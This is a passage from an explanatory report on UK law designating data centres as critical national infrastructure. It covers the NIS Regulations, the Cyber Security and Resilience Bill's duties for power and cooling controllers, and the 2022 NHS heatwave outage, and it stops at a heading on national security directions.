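# Data centres as critical infrastructure: the legal duties to secure power and cooling systems

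## What does critical infrastructure status mean, and which data centre systems are at stake?

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the electrical and cooling plant that keeps them running. Most digital services, including patient records, email and financial systems, run on these computers. According to the UK Government's policy paper *Data centres*, last updated in March 2026, 62% of large British businesses rely on data centre services. The industry measures data centres by electrical power because power limits how much equipment they can support. *Data centres*, a briefing for the UK Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), puts British capacity at about 2 gigawatts and cites a government estimate that the country will need around 6 gigawatts by 2030.

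Critical infrastructure means the facilities and networks that a country cannot do without, such as the power grid, the water supply and hospitals. Governments increasingly include data centres, as the United Kingdom has since September 2024. This status may not oblige operators to protect their data centres, including the small computers that control electricity and cooling. That depends on whether a statute places duties on the operator and whether its wording covers equipment such as pump controllers.

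### The label, the duty and the help

In the UK, critical national infrastructure (CNI) is an administrative category. The official definition, given on the National Protective Security Authority's *Contact Us* page, covers infrastructure whose loss or compromise could have a "major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services", or a significant impact on national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Each sector's lead government department decides which assets meet this definition. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer*, the department does this by identifying the sector's essential functions, the systems that provide them, and the ways those systems depend on each other. A sector can therefore be classed as CNI even if a particular building within it does not meet the definition.

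A government can give data centres critical infrastructure status without an Act of Parliament. The status itself imposes no duties on operators, so they cannot breach it. In March 2026, eighteen months after data centres received the status, the UK Government acknowledged in its paper that the sector still had "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

A legal duty comes from an Act or from regulations that ministers make under one. The main British example is the *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (the NIS Regulations), which bind each "operator of an essential service". A company automatically becomes one if it provides a listed type of service, relies on network and information systems to do so, and passes a size threshold. A regulator can also designate a smaller company by written notice if an incident there would be likely to disrupt the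 service significantly. Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate technical and organisational measures" to manage risks to the systems their service relies on. If an incident significantly affects the service, they must report it within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

When a company breaches these duties, the regulator can serve an enforcement notice and seek a court injunction if the company ignores it. It can also fine the company up to £1 million for a contravention that is not material, £8.5 million for a material one, and £17 million for a material one that created, or could have created, a significant risk to the service. Data centres were not on the list of services when the policy paper appeared. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, partly to add them.

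The NIS Regulations also use the word "designated" for the operators they bind, but designation under those Regulations creates enforceable duties. Designation as critical national infrastructure (CNI) does not do so by itself, and in 2024 it imposed none on data centre operators. Other legislation can attach duties to CNI status. Under regulation 191 of *The Space Industry Regulations 2021*, once the Secretary of State determines that a space site is CNI, the licensee must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the site's security, and must cooperate with the government's security advisers.

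In 2024, data centre operators got help that they can turn down without breaking any rule. Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024) listed a dedicated government team for data infrastructure, priority access to security services, and coordinated emergency response in a cyber attack or extreme weather.

### How electricity reaches the servers

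A small computer controls nearly every step between the grid and a server. Designs vary a good deal, but most large sites follow roughly the same sequence.

Power arrives from the grid at high voltage. Transformers step it down, and switchgear, which is essentially a bank of large circuit breakers, divides it among the parts of the site. At each main breaker, a protection relay measures the current and opens the breaker when it detects a fault. Older relays were electromechanical, but modern ones are programmable digital devices. A relay that trips when it shouldn't cuts power to everything downstream, and one that fails to trip lets a fault destroy equipment.

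The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and power electronics that keeps the servers running through short interruptions. A control board inside the UPS switches the servers between the grid, the batteries and a bypass around the whole unit within milliseconds. If the board fails, many units switch to bypass, which leaves the servers running but unprotected against the next dip in the grid supply. If the bypass also fails, the servers lose power immediately.

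UPS batteries typically last for minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start. Each generator has an engine controller that starts it and brings it up to speed. A transfer switch then moves the load to the generators. The switch is often controlled by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs one stored program repeatedly. If the engine controller or the PLC fails during a power cut, the site runs only until the batteries are flat.

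Operators build in duplicate systems, commonly two separate power paths to each rack of servers, so the failure of a single controller usually doesn't stop anything. Duplication is less effective when two controllers have the same software and settings, because their failures are not entirely independent.

### How heat leaves the chips

Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat. Fans push cool air through the machines in a conventional hall, but the dense racks that AI work requires use liquid coolant, which flows through metal plates on the chips. A coolant distribution unit circulates this liquid and passes its heat to a separate water loop. The unit's controller monitors temperature, pressure and flow, and adjusts pump speed and valves to match. If the pumps stop, the chips slow down and then switch off to avoid damage, within minutes at most and sooner in the densest racks.

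Larger pumps, with electronic drives that control their speed, move the warm water to chillers. These refrigeration machines have their own controllers and transfer the heat to cooling towers or fan-driven coolers outdoors. If the chillers fail, the water loop warms up, and how long the servers can keep running depends mostly on how much cold water the site has in reserve. The power and cooling chains also interact, because a UPS often powers the servers but not the chillers. Until the generators take over, the servers then keep producing heat that the chillers can't remove.

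The building management system (BMS) is the central computer system through which staff monitor the individual machines and change their settings. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how sensors send temperature and humidity readings to a building controller. The controller compares the readings with set points (the target values) and signals for more or less airflow if they have drifted. A wrong set point can do more harm than losing the BMS. If only the BMS fails, local controllers usually hold their last settings and the building stays cool, though staff can no longer see much of what is going on.

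Cooling can fail without an attack. According to the UK Government, two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed during a heatwave in July 2022. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust incurred £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs.

### Why these controllers differ from ordinary IT

Engineers call equipment of this sort operational technology (OT), meaning computers and controllers that monitor or change physical equipment. An ordinary IT security programme prioritises the confidentiality of information, then its integrity, then its availability. In OT, according to NIST, safety comes first and availability second, with confidentiality last. For example, losing the flow of chilled water matters far more than a stranger learning its temperature.

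That ordering changes what counts as good practice. An office IT department can install a security patch overnight and restart the machine, but restarting the controller of a running process may be unacceptable. Operators therefore have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both they and the vendor need to test an update before installation. Patching also gets harder as equipment ages. NIST gives typical IT components a life of three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, and notes that some OT systems last more than 20. By then the vendor may have stopped issuing patches. Many older devices also lack encryption, password protection or error logs, and don't have enough memory to add them. Sometimes only one vendor can service the equipment, and it may withdraw support if the owner installs another company's security software.

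NIST recommends compensating controls in such cases, for example a firewall that inspects traffic before it reaches a controller too old to run anti-malware software. These controls are needed more now because OT has lost much of its isolation. Cheap, standard network equipment has replaced proprietary links, bringing remote access and connections to corporate networks. A legal duty to patch every device within a fixed number of days would be hard to meet in a plant room. Requiring "appropriate and proportionate" measures instead would allow operators to rely on the firewall, but would leave them less sure what is enough.

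### Is a pump controller a "network and information system"?

The NIS Regulations protect "network and information systems" and do not mention pumps, chillers or operational technology. If the phrase covered only office networks and databases, an operator could comply in full while ignoring the plant room. Whether the Regulations cover power and cooling systems therefore depends on the definition in regulation 1.

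The definition covers electronic communications networks, devices, and the digital data that either of them handles. The part on devices covers "any device or group of interconnected or related devices", so long as at least one of them, "pursuant to a program", performs "automatic processing of digital data". A coolant pump's controller qualifies because it is a device that converts a sensor's signal into digital data and processes it automatically. Its stored program compares the sensor reading with the set point and works out a new pump speed many times a minute. A purely mechanical thermostat would not qualify, since it has no program. A simple sensor or valve with no processor of its own can still be covered as part of a "group" that includes the controller.

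The regulations define security as the ability to resist actions that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or related services. This definition also covers power and cooling controls, because someone who alters a set point without permission has compromised the integrity of data.

Regulators read the definition broadly. The Information Commissioner's Office, in *Key concepts and definitions*, explains it as "basically any computer system" that processes digital data. The energy regulator, Ofgem, applies the same words to industrial plant in its *NIS Guidance for Downstream Gas and Electricity Operators of Essential Services* (2022). Ofgem counts programmable local controllers among the systems likely to support an essential service. It also lists ancillary systems that may be in scope, including ventilation and air conditioning, power supply, chilled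 water and building management systems.

Ofgem has no authority over data centres, and its use of "may" leaves the point uncertain. But the case for including cooling looks stronger for a data centre than for a power station, where chilled water only supports electricity generation. The UK Government describes a data centre service as including the electricity supply and environmental control, so cooling is part of what the customer buys.

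The duty covers a system only if it meets the definition and the essential service relies on it. Ofgem tells energy companies to include any system where an incident could significantly affect the continuity of the service. That standard would cover the controller on a main cooling loop but not the one that runs the lift in the office wing.

### Who owns the building, who runs the plant

A duty also needs someone to bear it, and in this industry the company that uses the computers is often not the one that runs the chillers. Clark and colleagues sort data centres into enterprise, co-location, hyperscale (the very large sites of the big cloud companies) and AI facilities. The usual arrangements look like this:

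| Type | Who owns the building | Who runs power and cooling | Who uses the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | The organisation it serves | The same organisation, sometimes through a contractor | The same organisation |
| Colocation | The colocation company or its landlord | The colocation company | Tenants, on machines they install themselves |
| Cloud (hyperscale) | The cloud company, or a developer that leases to it | Usually the cloud company; sometimes the landlord | Customers who rent computing over the internet |
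| AI | A cloud company, an AI developer or a specialist builder | Any of these, or a contractor | Often a single AI developer |

The AI row is vague because that category describes what a data centre is used for, while the other three describe business arrangements. An AI data centre can fall into any of those three. For example, a developer that trains models in a leased building may have no access to the cooling controls.

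These differences already have legal effects in Britain. The NIS Regulations place a separate duty on cloud computing providers, other than small ones, that have their head office or a nominated representative in the country. Such a provider must manage the risks to the network and information systems it relies on to deliver its cloud service. On a plain reading, those systems include the chiller controls in a building the provider runs for itself. A colocation company with identical chillers had no such duty in March 2026.

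## What did the UK's 2024 designation change?

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced the designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure (CNI) on 12 September 2024, the first new designation since the space and defence sectors in 2015. In its press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said that a new data infrastructure team of senior officials would monitor threats and arrange access to security agencies and the emergency services. The status covers both data centre buildings and cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

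DSIT also predicted that the status would deter cyber criminals, though it did not explain why a criminal would care about an administrative category.

DSIT's *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023), a consultation paper published nine months before the designation, gives the official criteria for CNI. Harm to either essential services or national security is enough to meet them. The essential services test includes services whose failure could cause significant loss of life, and it takes economic and social effects into account. "Infrastructure" includes systems, processes and essential workers as well as buildings, so a cooling system could in principle count. DSIT expected some parts of the data centre sector to meet the definition.

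The designation did not oblige operators to do anything. Chris Bryant, then the minister for data protection and telecoms, announced no new duty, regulator or penalty in his statement to Parliament on the day of the announcement, *Data and Digital Infrastructure* (2024). He said that designation would reduce risks "through an improvement to the Government's visibility and engagement" with the industry, and that DSIT would study the precautions operators already took and look for areas where they needed support. He also made data infrastructure a sub-sector of communications, which put it under the existing CNI arrangements that the Cabinet Office leads. *Data Centres officially designated as "Critical National Infrastructure"*, by the law firm CMS, likewise told clients to expect no immediate legislative change.

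The strongest evidence that the designation created no duties is that the UK Government itself admitted to a "regulatory gap" eighteen months later. Ministers had a reason to stress the gap because they were promoting the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the NIS Regulations support their account. The duties on large cloud providers date from 2018, so they did not come from the designation.

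### The duties proposed in 2023

The government treated CNI status and legal duties as separate matters from the start. DSIT discussed the status in a chapter on "voluntary measures and industry support structures" and its proposed duties in another. It told owners of critical systems to expect more support and scrutiny from officials, and said that new rules for the sector might follow if existing ones were inadequate.

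The case for duties rested partly on inspections of a sample of data centres, which DSIT had carried out with the government's cyber and physical security agencies, including through voluntary audits. They found generally high standards, but also gaps and inconsistencies. The risks DSIT listed included cyber attacks, intruders, disloyal staff, equipment failure, insecure suppliers and hostile owners. It also listed heat, flooding, disruption to the electricity grid and the concentration of the market, in which the ten largest operators earn about 80% of the revenue.

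DSIT argued on economic grounds that an outage can cost the country far more than it costs the operator. A colocation company may install only the protection its customers ask for. It may also treat anything worse as force majeure, an event outside its control for which it is not liable, and decide that preparing for it isn't worth the money. Both choices can make commercial sense but leave hospitals or banks exposed to outages.

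The evidence on power and cooling controls came from a 2022 call for views. Respondents warned that the security of operational technology (OT) had fallen behind that of ordinary IT, and that connecting the two was increasing the danger. DSIT reported this as respondents' opinion and did not endorse it. Data centre operators and cloud companies mostly told the department that they already had the risks under control. Other respondents, such as research institutions and consultancies, were less confident and wanted stronger intervention.

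DSIT proposed to regulate "third-party" data centres, which sell colocation or rent out their own servers. Their operators would have to register with a regulator, take appropriate and proportionate security measures, and report significant incidents. The regulator could also make particular standards and tests compulsory. DSIT named the equipment that the measures could cover, including uninterruptible power supplies, generators, industrial control systems and building management software. This list is much more explicit than the general definition in the NIS Regulations, and would have left little doubt that the measures could cover plant-room controllers. However, DSIT was only proposing a power to set requirements, and its draft baseline measures were broad outcomes such as access control and recovery testing.

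The proposal left out enterprise data centres. DSIT reasoned that regulation of the owner's own sector already covered them, and that fewer outside organisations depended on each one. It had not decided how to treat sites that cloud companies own and run. It also leaned against exempting sites below a size such as 1 megawatt, because a small site may hold the backups for a larger one. (The Bill nevertheless uses 1 megawatt as its main threshold.)

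### How the industry answered

In its *Response to the Department for Science, Innovation, and Technology Consultation* (2024), the trade association techUK rejected the premise of DSIT's proposed regulation, reporting that most of its members saw no unaddressed risk in the data centres it would cover. It also complained that the government had relied on internal analysis without letting the industry see it. The complaint has some merit. DSIT's estimate that outages cost customers about £0.7 billion in lost productivity in 2019 depends on an assumption that data centres cause half of all cloud outages, and the government repeated the figure in 2026 without mentioning the assumption.

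techUK also feared that a separate regime would duplicate the NIS Regulations, which the government was already planning to update. It asked ministers to pause and to consider aligning with the EU's rules. The Bill partly meets this objection, because it adds data centres to the NIS Regulations instead of creating a separate regime. DSIT has been slow to reply in its own name: in July 2026 its consultation page still carried the message "We are analysing your feedback".

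Critical national infrastructure (CNI) status got a more mixed reception. techUK thought it might bring exemption from planned power cuts and priority for fuel, and might attract investment, but it also expected extra reporting obligations and worried about costs. When the designation came without those obligations, techUK and the data centre company Equinix both welcomed it in the government's press release.

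The association also objected that no part of a data centre intrinsically fits the CNI definition. A well-designed service runs from several sites and keeps copies of its data, so it should survive the loss of one building, or even of all of one operator's buildings. On this view, a data centre is critical only while a critical service depends on it alone. Its status therefore depends on its tenants, who can change, and the operator may not know what they run. The argument holds if the backup site survives whatever disables the first one.

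### The heatwave failure of July 2022

The government's case study for regulating data centres is an incident at Guy's and St Thomas', a large NHS trust in London. The trust had two data centres, one at each main hospital, and had designed each to take over if the other failed. Together they ran 371 IT systems. Both failed on the afternoon of 19 July 2022, when the temperature in London passed 40°C for the first time.

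The trust's review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), records the first high-temperature alert at Guy's at 11:29, at 26°C. At 12:18 a high-pressure safety switch tripped and shut down one of the cooling units, and 17 more trips followed within about 40 minutes. By 14:16 the room had reached 50.3°C, compared with a normal temperature of around 20°C.

Staff at St Thomas' had planned to cool the outdoor condensers, which release the building's heat, by hosing them with water, but a broken hose connector delayed them. The recorded temperature in the St Thomas' computer room reached 36.2°C, which was within the manufacturer's limit, but storage disks began to fail. The trust suspects a combination of heat, very dry air and old equipment. Both rooms were back to normal temperatures by 17:20, but most of the computer recovery took several weeks.

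Doctors lost access to patient records, and staff went back to paper for prescriptions and test orders. Over the two worst weeks, planned surgical admissions fell to 71% of their usual level and diagnostic tests to 68%. By January 2023 the trust's reviewers had identified one case of moderate harm to a patient and none of serious harm. The £1.4 million that the government cites was unplanned spending on technology, including cloud backups and specialist recovery of data from damaged disks. It doesn't include the cost of delayed treatment, so the full cost was presumably higher.

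The trust found no evidence that sabotage or a cyber attack caused this accident, and it had known about several of the weaknesses. In 2018 a contractor had advised moving the St Thomas' condensers to improve the airflow, but the trust left them in place and took other precautions. The cooling equipment at Guy's was near the end of its life. The trust also called the division of responsibility "complex and confusing". Its IT department managed the rooms, the technology company Atos managed much of the computing equipment, and a third company serviced the air conditioning through a subcontractor.

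The incident is good evidence against relying on a backup exposed to the same weather as the main site, though techUK could fairly answer that best practice puts the copies further apart. It supports securing cooling controllers only indirectly, by showing how quickly a hospital loses its records once the cooling stops, whatever the cause. Better passwords and firewalls would not have kept either room cool, though newer equipment and better-placed condensers might have.

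The failure also fits poorly with the government's original plan. The trust ran these data centres for its own use, which made them enterprise sites of the kind that DSIT proposed in 2023 to leave out. The NIS Regulations also already covered healthcare. The failure is therefore weaker evidence about unregulated colocation companies than the government's use of it suggests.

### Has the status helped developers?

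The designation can also be read as mainly a growth measure. DSIT announced it together with a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire, for which the developer DC01UK had just submitted plans to the local council. DSIT promised that the project would create over 700 local jobs and support 13,740 data and technology jobs across the country. It also said CNI status would encourage businesses to invest.

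Ministers have since used the status to argue for easier planning. In November 2025 the government asked Parliament to let large data centres seek permission through the national infrastructure regime, in which a minister decides instead of the local council. The minister who opened the debate cited the CNI designation as recognition of how much the country depends on data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025). In the Lords, the government also linked the designation to the industrial strategy (Westminster Brief, *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations*).

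However, the new route did not legally depend on the designation. A planning lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons said data centres could technically have used the national regime since 2013. In *National Infrastructure Planning*, the planning minister, Pennycook (2025), traced the change to a consultation on planning policy and economic growth. According to the UK Government, no data centre had received consent this way as of 23 March 2026.

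Developers have made similar arguments in ordinary planning appeals. At an inquiry into a data centre at Manor Farm in Slough, the developer's lawyers argued that ministers did not want the planning system to block the "critical national role" of data centres (*Appellant closing submissions*, 2025). The developer won. In its decision letter, the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2026) accepted that the Slough area was 1,259 megawatts short of capacity. It gave significant weight to that need and to the economic benefits, but did not cite CNI status in that reasoning.

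A former landfill site at Iver, in Buckinghamshire, offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Ministers refused a 163,000-square-metre data centre there in October 2023 and approved one of up to 72,000 square metres in July 2025, ten months after the designation. The new status may not explain the approval, because the second scheme was less than half the size and the government had relaxed its green belt policy in the meantime. In its approval letter, the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2025) relied on jobs, need and the lack of alternative sites, again without mentioning CNI. The status did not protect the permission either. Gowling WLG's *Government concedes Buckinghamshire data centre judicial review* reports that the government later conceded a court challenge over environmental assessment, and that the High Court was likely to quash the approval.

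The "significant planning and regulatory implications" that CMS's *Powering the Future* attributed to the designation are hard to find in these two decisions. Planning policy already tells decision-makers to provide for data centres, so developers have little need for the CNI label. However, two decisions are a small sample, and the status may influence councils or investors in ways that don't appear in decision letters.

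The government says the status is about protection as well as growth. In January 2026 it was asked in Parliament what safeguards it planned for large AI and data centre infrastructure. The junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* that officials were working with the industry to monitor and reduce threats. He cited the CNI designation and the Bill, though only the Bill would place duties on operators.

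## What would the UK Bill require of data centre operators?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place the first sector-wide security duties on British data centres, but as of 5 December 2026 it is not law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill can become law only after both Houses agree on its text and it receives Royal Assent.

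The Bill has been before Parliament for more than a year. According to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page, it was introduced on 12 November 2025, went through a committee of MPs in February 2026, and was reintroduced in a new session in May. MPs passed it on 16 June, and the Lords began detailed scrutiny on 1 September.

The data centre duties would start only after ministers make regulations under the Act, known as secondary legislation. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, updated in June 2026, ministers' powers to extend the regime begin on the day of Royal Assent, and the rules on information sharing begin two months later. The measures on incident reporting and national security directions, including penalties for ignoring those directions, also depend on secondary legislation. The government planned to consult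 on the regulations in 2026, publish a response, lay them before Parliament and then give companies time to adjust. On that timetable, operators are unlikely to have enforceable duties until some way into 2027.

The opposition complained in committee that MPs could not properly judge a Bill that leaves so much to future regulations. Narayan, the minister in charge, replied that details such as the threshold for reporting an incident do not belong in an Act, and that witnesses had welcomed the flexibility (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, 2026). Both sides have a point, but for now operators can tell from the Bill only what kind of duty they will have, and not how much they will have to do to meet it.

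### Which data centres the Bill covers

Clause 4 adds data infrastructure to the sectors in the NIS Regulations. In the text as introduced, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), a data centre service is the provision of a physical structure that contains an area for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment. The structure must also provide "supporting infrastructure" for that equipment, which means one or more of the following:

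- electricity supply
- environmental control, including heating, ventilation, air conditioning, and control of dust, humidity and flames
- infrastructure that keeps the data centre and its IT equipment secure
- infrastructure that keeps them resilient

This wording makes power and cooling part of the regulated service, which strengthens the case that the duties cover the plant room. An operator would struggle to argue that its service does not rely on the computers that control power and cooling. The UK government also counts control systems as network and information systems, and gives a water company's pump controls as an example.

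The Bill's duties apply to operators of data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the data centre is run "on an enterprise basis". An operator that meets the threshold automatically becomes an operator of an essential service, even if it is established abroad. Public telecoms networks stay outside the regime because the Communications Act already regulates them.

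A data centre counts as an enterprise data centre if a person owns or manages it in connection with their own undertaking, and its sole purpose is to provide IT services for that undertaking. Some owners could take on duties unexpectedly because of the word "sole". Suppose a bank runs a 6-megawatt data centre for itself, which is below the enterprise threshold. If the bank rents a room to another company, the site no longer serves only the bank, so the 1-megawatt threshold applies and the bank has duties. The bank might argue that the rented room is a separate data centre, since the Bill's definition of a structure includes part of a building.

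The definition also includes a group of structures, so an operator that split a 3-megawatt site into four small buildings might still be covered. Clause 4 contains no test for when neighbouring buildings form a group, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, would probably have to set one in guidance.

Clause 5 extends the duties to data centres that the government runs or that others run for it. It exempts services that MI5, MI6 or GCHQ provide. It also exempts a service "to the extent that" a company provides it commercially on the government's behalf to handle material classified as secret or top secret. A company with one secret hall and nine ordinary ones would still have duties for the nine. The second exemption covers only commercial providers, so on a plain reading a department that stored such material in its own data centre would not qualify. The UK Government describes this exemption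 more loosely, as covering services that handle secret or top secret data on its behalf.

### Maximum power or normal power?

The thresholds depend on "rated IT load", which the government has described in two ways that can give opposite answers about whether a data centre meets them. In the Bill as introduced, it is "the maximum electrical power available" for operating the data centre's IT equipment. In its March 2026 factsheet, the UK Government wrote that it measures the power supply to installed IT equipment "during normal operation".

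The two agree about a large, busy site. They can disagree about one that is half empty, or that is full of servers which seldom all work hard at once. Some hypothetical sites show the difference:

| Site | Power available to IT equipment | Power the equipment normally uses | Under the Bill's definition | Under the factsheet's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation, half full | 1.6 MW | 0.7 MW | In scope | Out of scope |
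| Colocation, full | 1.2 MW | 0.9 MW | In scope | Out of scope |
| Colocation, full | 3 MW | 2.2 MW | In scope | In scope |
| Enterprise, half full | 16 MW | 7 MW | In scope | Out of scope |

If Parliament enacts the definition as introduced, the Bill's wording will take precedence over the factsheet's, because a factsheet has no legal force. Even the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) carry a disclaimer that they are not part of the Bill and that Parliament has not endorsed them. The two amendments that MPs debated with clause 4 in February concerned the regulator and did not address the definition, so a change in committee does not explain the factsheet's wording.

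The factsheet's wording may be loose, or it may be meant to exclude backup capacity. A hall with duplicate 0.8-megawatt power paths can normally power 0.8 megawatts of equipment, so it would be odd to count the spare path and treat the hall as a 1.6-megawatt site. The Bill's phrase "maximum electrical power available" does not explicitly rule this out, so guidance would be useful.

The Bill's test of maximum power is better for a regulator than a test of normal use. An operator can work out maximum power from the electrical design before the first tenant arrives, and the figure changes only when someone alters the plant. Under a test of normal use, a colocation company could gain duties when a tenant moves in and lose them when the tenant leaves. The Bill's test is also closer to industry practice, as capacity is usually expressed as the maximum power a data centre can draw, according to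 Clark and colleagues. The drawback is that it also covers some half-empty buildings whose failure would affect few people.

Industry figures still need careful reading because they may include power for cooling. A site with a 1.3-megawatt grid connection that reserves 0.4 megawatts for chillers, pumps and electrical losses has only 0.9 megawatts for IT equipment, which is below the threshold on either reading.

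### The security duty

An operator in scope would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, as power and water companies already must. It would also have to take measures to prevent incidents affecting its network and information systems and to minimise their impact, with the aim of keeping the service running.

The UK government describes the regime as "all-hazards". It covers power cuts, equipment failure, human error, intruders and environmental damage as well as hacking and malware. The operator of a cooling system would therefore have to consider the risk of a flood damaging its controllers as well as the risk of a criminal logging in to them.

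The duty is narrower than the term "all-hazards" suggests. The government says that organisations must manage such risks if they relate to the functioning of the network and information systems behind the service. A flooded controller clearly meets that condition. A worn-out condenser, of the kind that contributed to the hospital failures in the 2022 heatwave, is a harder case because it has no program and processes no data, and the servers that overheat when it fails may belong to a tenant. Ofcom could argue that controllers cannot serve their purpose if the machines they control do not work. An operator could reply that this would extend a law about computer systems to refrigeration equipment.

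Clause 4 does not specify how an operator should secure a pump controller, how quickly to patch it or whether a contractor may connect to it from home. The UK Government says secondary legislation may set more detailed duties, including requirements to strengthen physical as well as cyber resilience.

### Registering with Ofcom

A data centre operator would have to give Ofcom the details listed in clause 13 within three months of becoming an operator of essential services. These are its name and registered or principal office, the names of its directors or partners, and up-to-date contact details, including email addresses and telephone numbers. It would have to report any change within seven days. An overseas operator may also have to nominate someone in the UK to act on its behalf.

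Narayan said in committee that this information would let regulators monitor their sector and its cyber-resilience (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 13*, 2026). That seems optimistic, because the list is short and leaves out where the data centres are, their rated IT load, who uses them and who maintains the cooling. A company with one hall would fill in the same form as a company with thirty. Ofcom could request the rest in an information notice, which operators would have to answer, and the government has said that it may add categories through secondary legislation.

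### Reporting incidents and near misses

The Bill would add a requirement to send Ofcom an initial notification within 24 hours of discovering a qualifying incident, with a full report still due within the existing 72-hour deadline. According to Business Quarter, the notification would give basic information about the organisation, the service and the incident, and the report would describe the incident's nature, consequences and potential impact, as far as the company knows them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, would receive each at the same time as Ofcom.

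An MP on the committee asked whether rapid reporting might conflict with the confidentiality that data centres promise their customers. Narayan answered that the first notification requires much less than the full one, but still gives the NCSC and others a chance to counter wider risks. This answer addresses the burden of reporting better than it does confidentiality, since even a short notice may reveal something a customer wanted to keep private.

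The Bill also greatly widens the set of incidents that operators must report. According to the UK Government, data centre operators must report any incident that has, could have had, or is likely to have a significant impact on the operation or security of the systems behind the service, on the continuity of the service in the UK, or in the UK in some other way.

An intruder might raise the temperature set point in a building management system, and an engineer might notice before the servers get warm. The current rule would probably not require the operator to report this, because no customer has lost anything. The Bill would require a report if the change could have had a significant impact. The aim is to give regulators earlier warning. The government's example is a hospital whose attackers are inside its systems but have not yet locked anyone out.

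The duty to report incidents is wider and clearer than the duty to prevent them. Service continuity is a separate trigger for reporting, so an operator may have to report a failure that did not affect any computer system. The government says it included continuity and near misses for data centres to capture disruptions "even when network systems aren't directly affected". For example, the failure of the worn-out condenser would be reportable if it significantly interrupted the service, whether or not the security duty had required the operator to replace the condenser.

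It is hard to set a limit on "could have had". Data centres contain duplicate equipment so that single failures do no harm, but some of those failures could have been serious if the backup had failed too. Whenever a generator starts during a power cut, one could say that the site would have lost power without it. A literal reading of the test might therefore lead to many reports about backup systems that worked, but if operators read it narrowly, they might not report the failure of one controller even when its duplicate has the same software fault.

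The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 21 August, includes two relevant amendments from Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister. One would delete "could have had" from the definition of a data centre incident. The other would change the general definition of an incident from an event "capable of having" an adverse effect to one "likely to have" it. Under her wording, operators would avoid making many trivial reports. They probably wouldn't have to report the set-point attack either, since an attack that staff have already stopped is no longer likely to affect anyone. According to Business Quarter, by late November the legislation still covered some incidents that had caused no immediate disruption, so she seems not to have achieved her general aim. The government intends to use secondary legislation to list the factors that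 make an impact significant, and that list will largely determine which incidents operators must report in practice.

After submitting the full report, an operator would also have to identify the customers that the incident is likely to have harmed, send them the relevant details and keep them informed as the incident develops. For a colocation company, the customers are presumably the tenants whose machines it houses. If one tenant is a software company that serves hospitals, the hospitals would have to rely on the software company for news.

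### Ofcom's powers, penalties and the code of practice

The Bill as introduced made Ofcom and the technology secretary joint regulators of data centres. Data centre companies objected that having two regulators would complicate matters and blur accountability, and in February the government moved amendments 11 and 12 to make Ofcom the sole regulator. The government's June summary lists Ofcom as the only regulator for data infrastructure throughout the UK.

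Ofcom would be able to demand information, carry out inspections, interview staff and enter premises to examine the infrastructure, according to the UK Government. An inspector could therefore examine the chiller controls and ask engineers who has the password. It is less certain that Ofcom will have enough staff for this work. During the February debate, the opposition pointed out that Ofcom and other regulators had just told MPs how hard it was to recruit skilled cyber security staff, and asked what the government had done to assess the extra burden. The Bill would let regulators recover their full costs from the companies they regulate, but Ofcom would still need to find inspectors who understand both networks and cooling plant.

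If an operator breaks the rules, Ofcom could issue a formal notification, order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while a breach continues. The Bill also simplifies the penalty bands and raises the maximum fine, which is currently £17 million whatever the company's size. As introduced, it capped fines for the more serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and for others at £10 million or 2%. The 4% cap applies once turnover passes £425 million, so a cloud company with a turnover of £50 billion could in theory be fined up to £2 billion.

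The company pays these fines. Baroness Morgan of Cotes and Baroness Kidron tabled a new clause to let regulators also fine senior executives who consented to a breach or whose neglect caused it. The clause would have covered directors and managers, and would have required the regulator to give them notice and hear their side before fining them.

The statutory code of practice will probably matter more from day to day than the penalties. The technology secretary would issue it, and Ofcom would follow it in its assessments. A code can be far more specific than an Act, and this one could recommend, for example, that operators keep building management systems off the office network or test what happens when a cooling controller fails.

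Ministers' control over the code has drawn criticism in the Lords. As introduced there, clause 37 gave the technology secretary a power to change, by regulations, the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny that a code must go through. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* records that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed removing this power in response to a recommendation from the Lords committee on delegated powers. The concern is understandable because operators will learn most of what the law expects of them from the code.

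### Directions for national security

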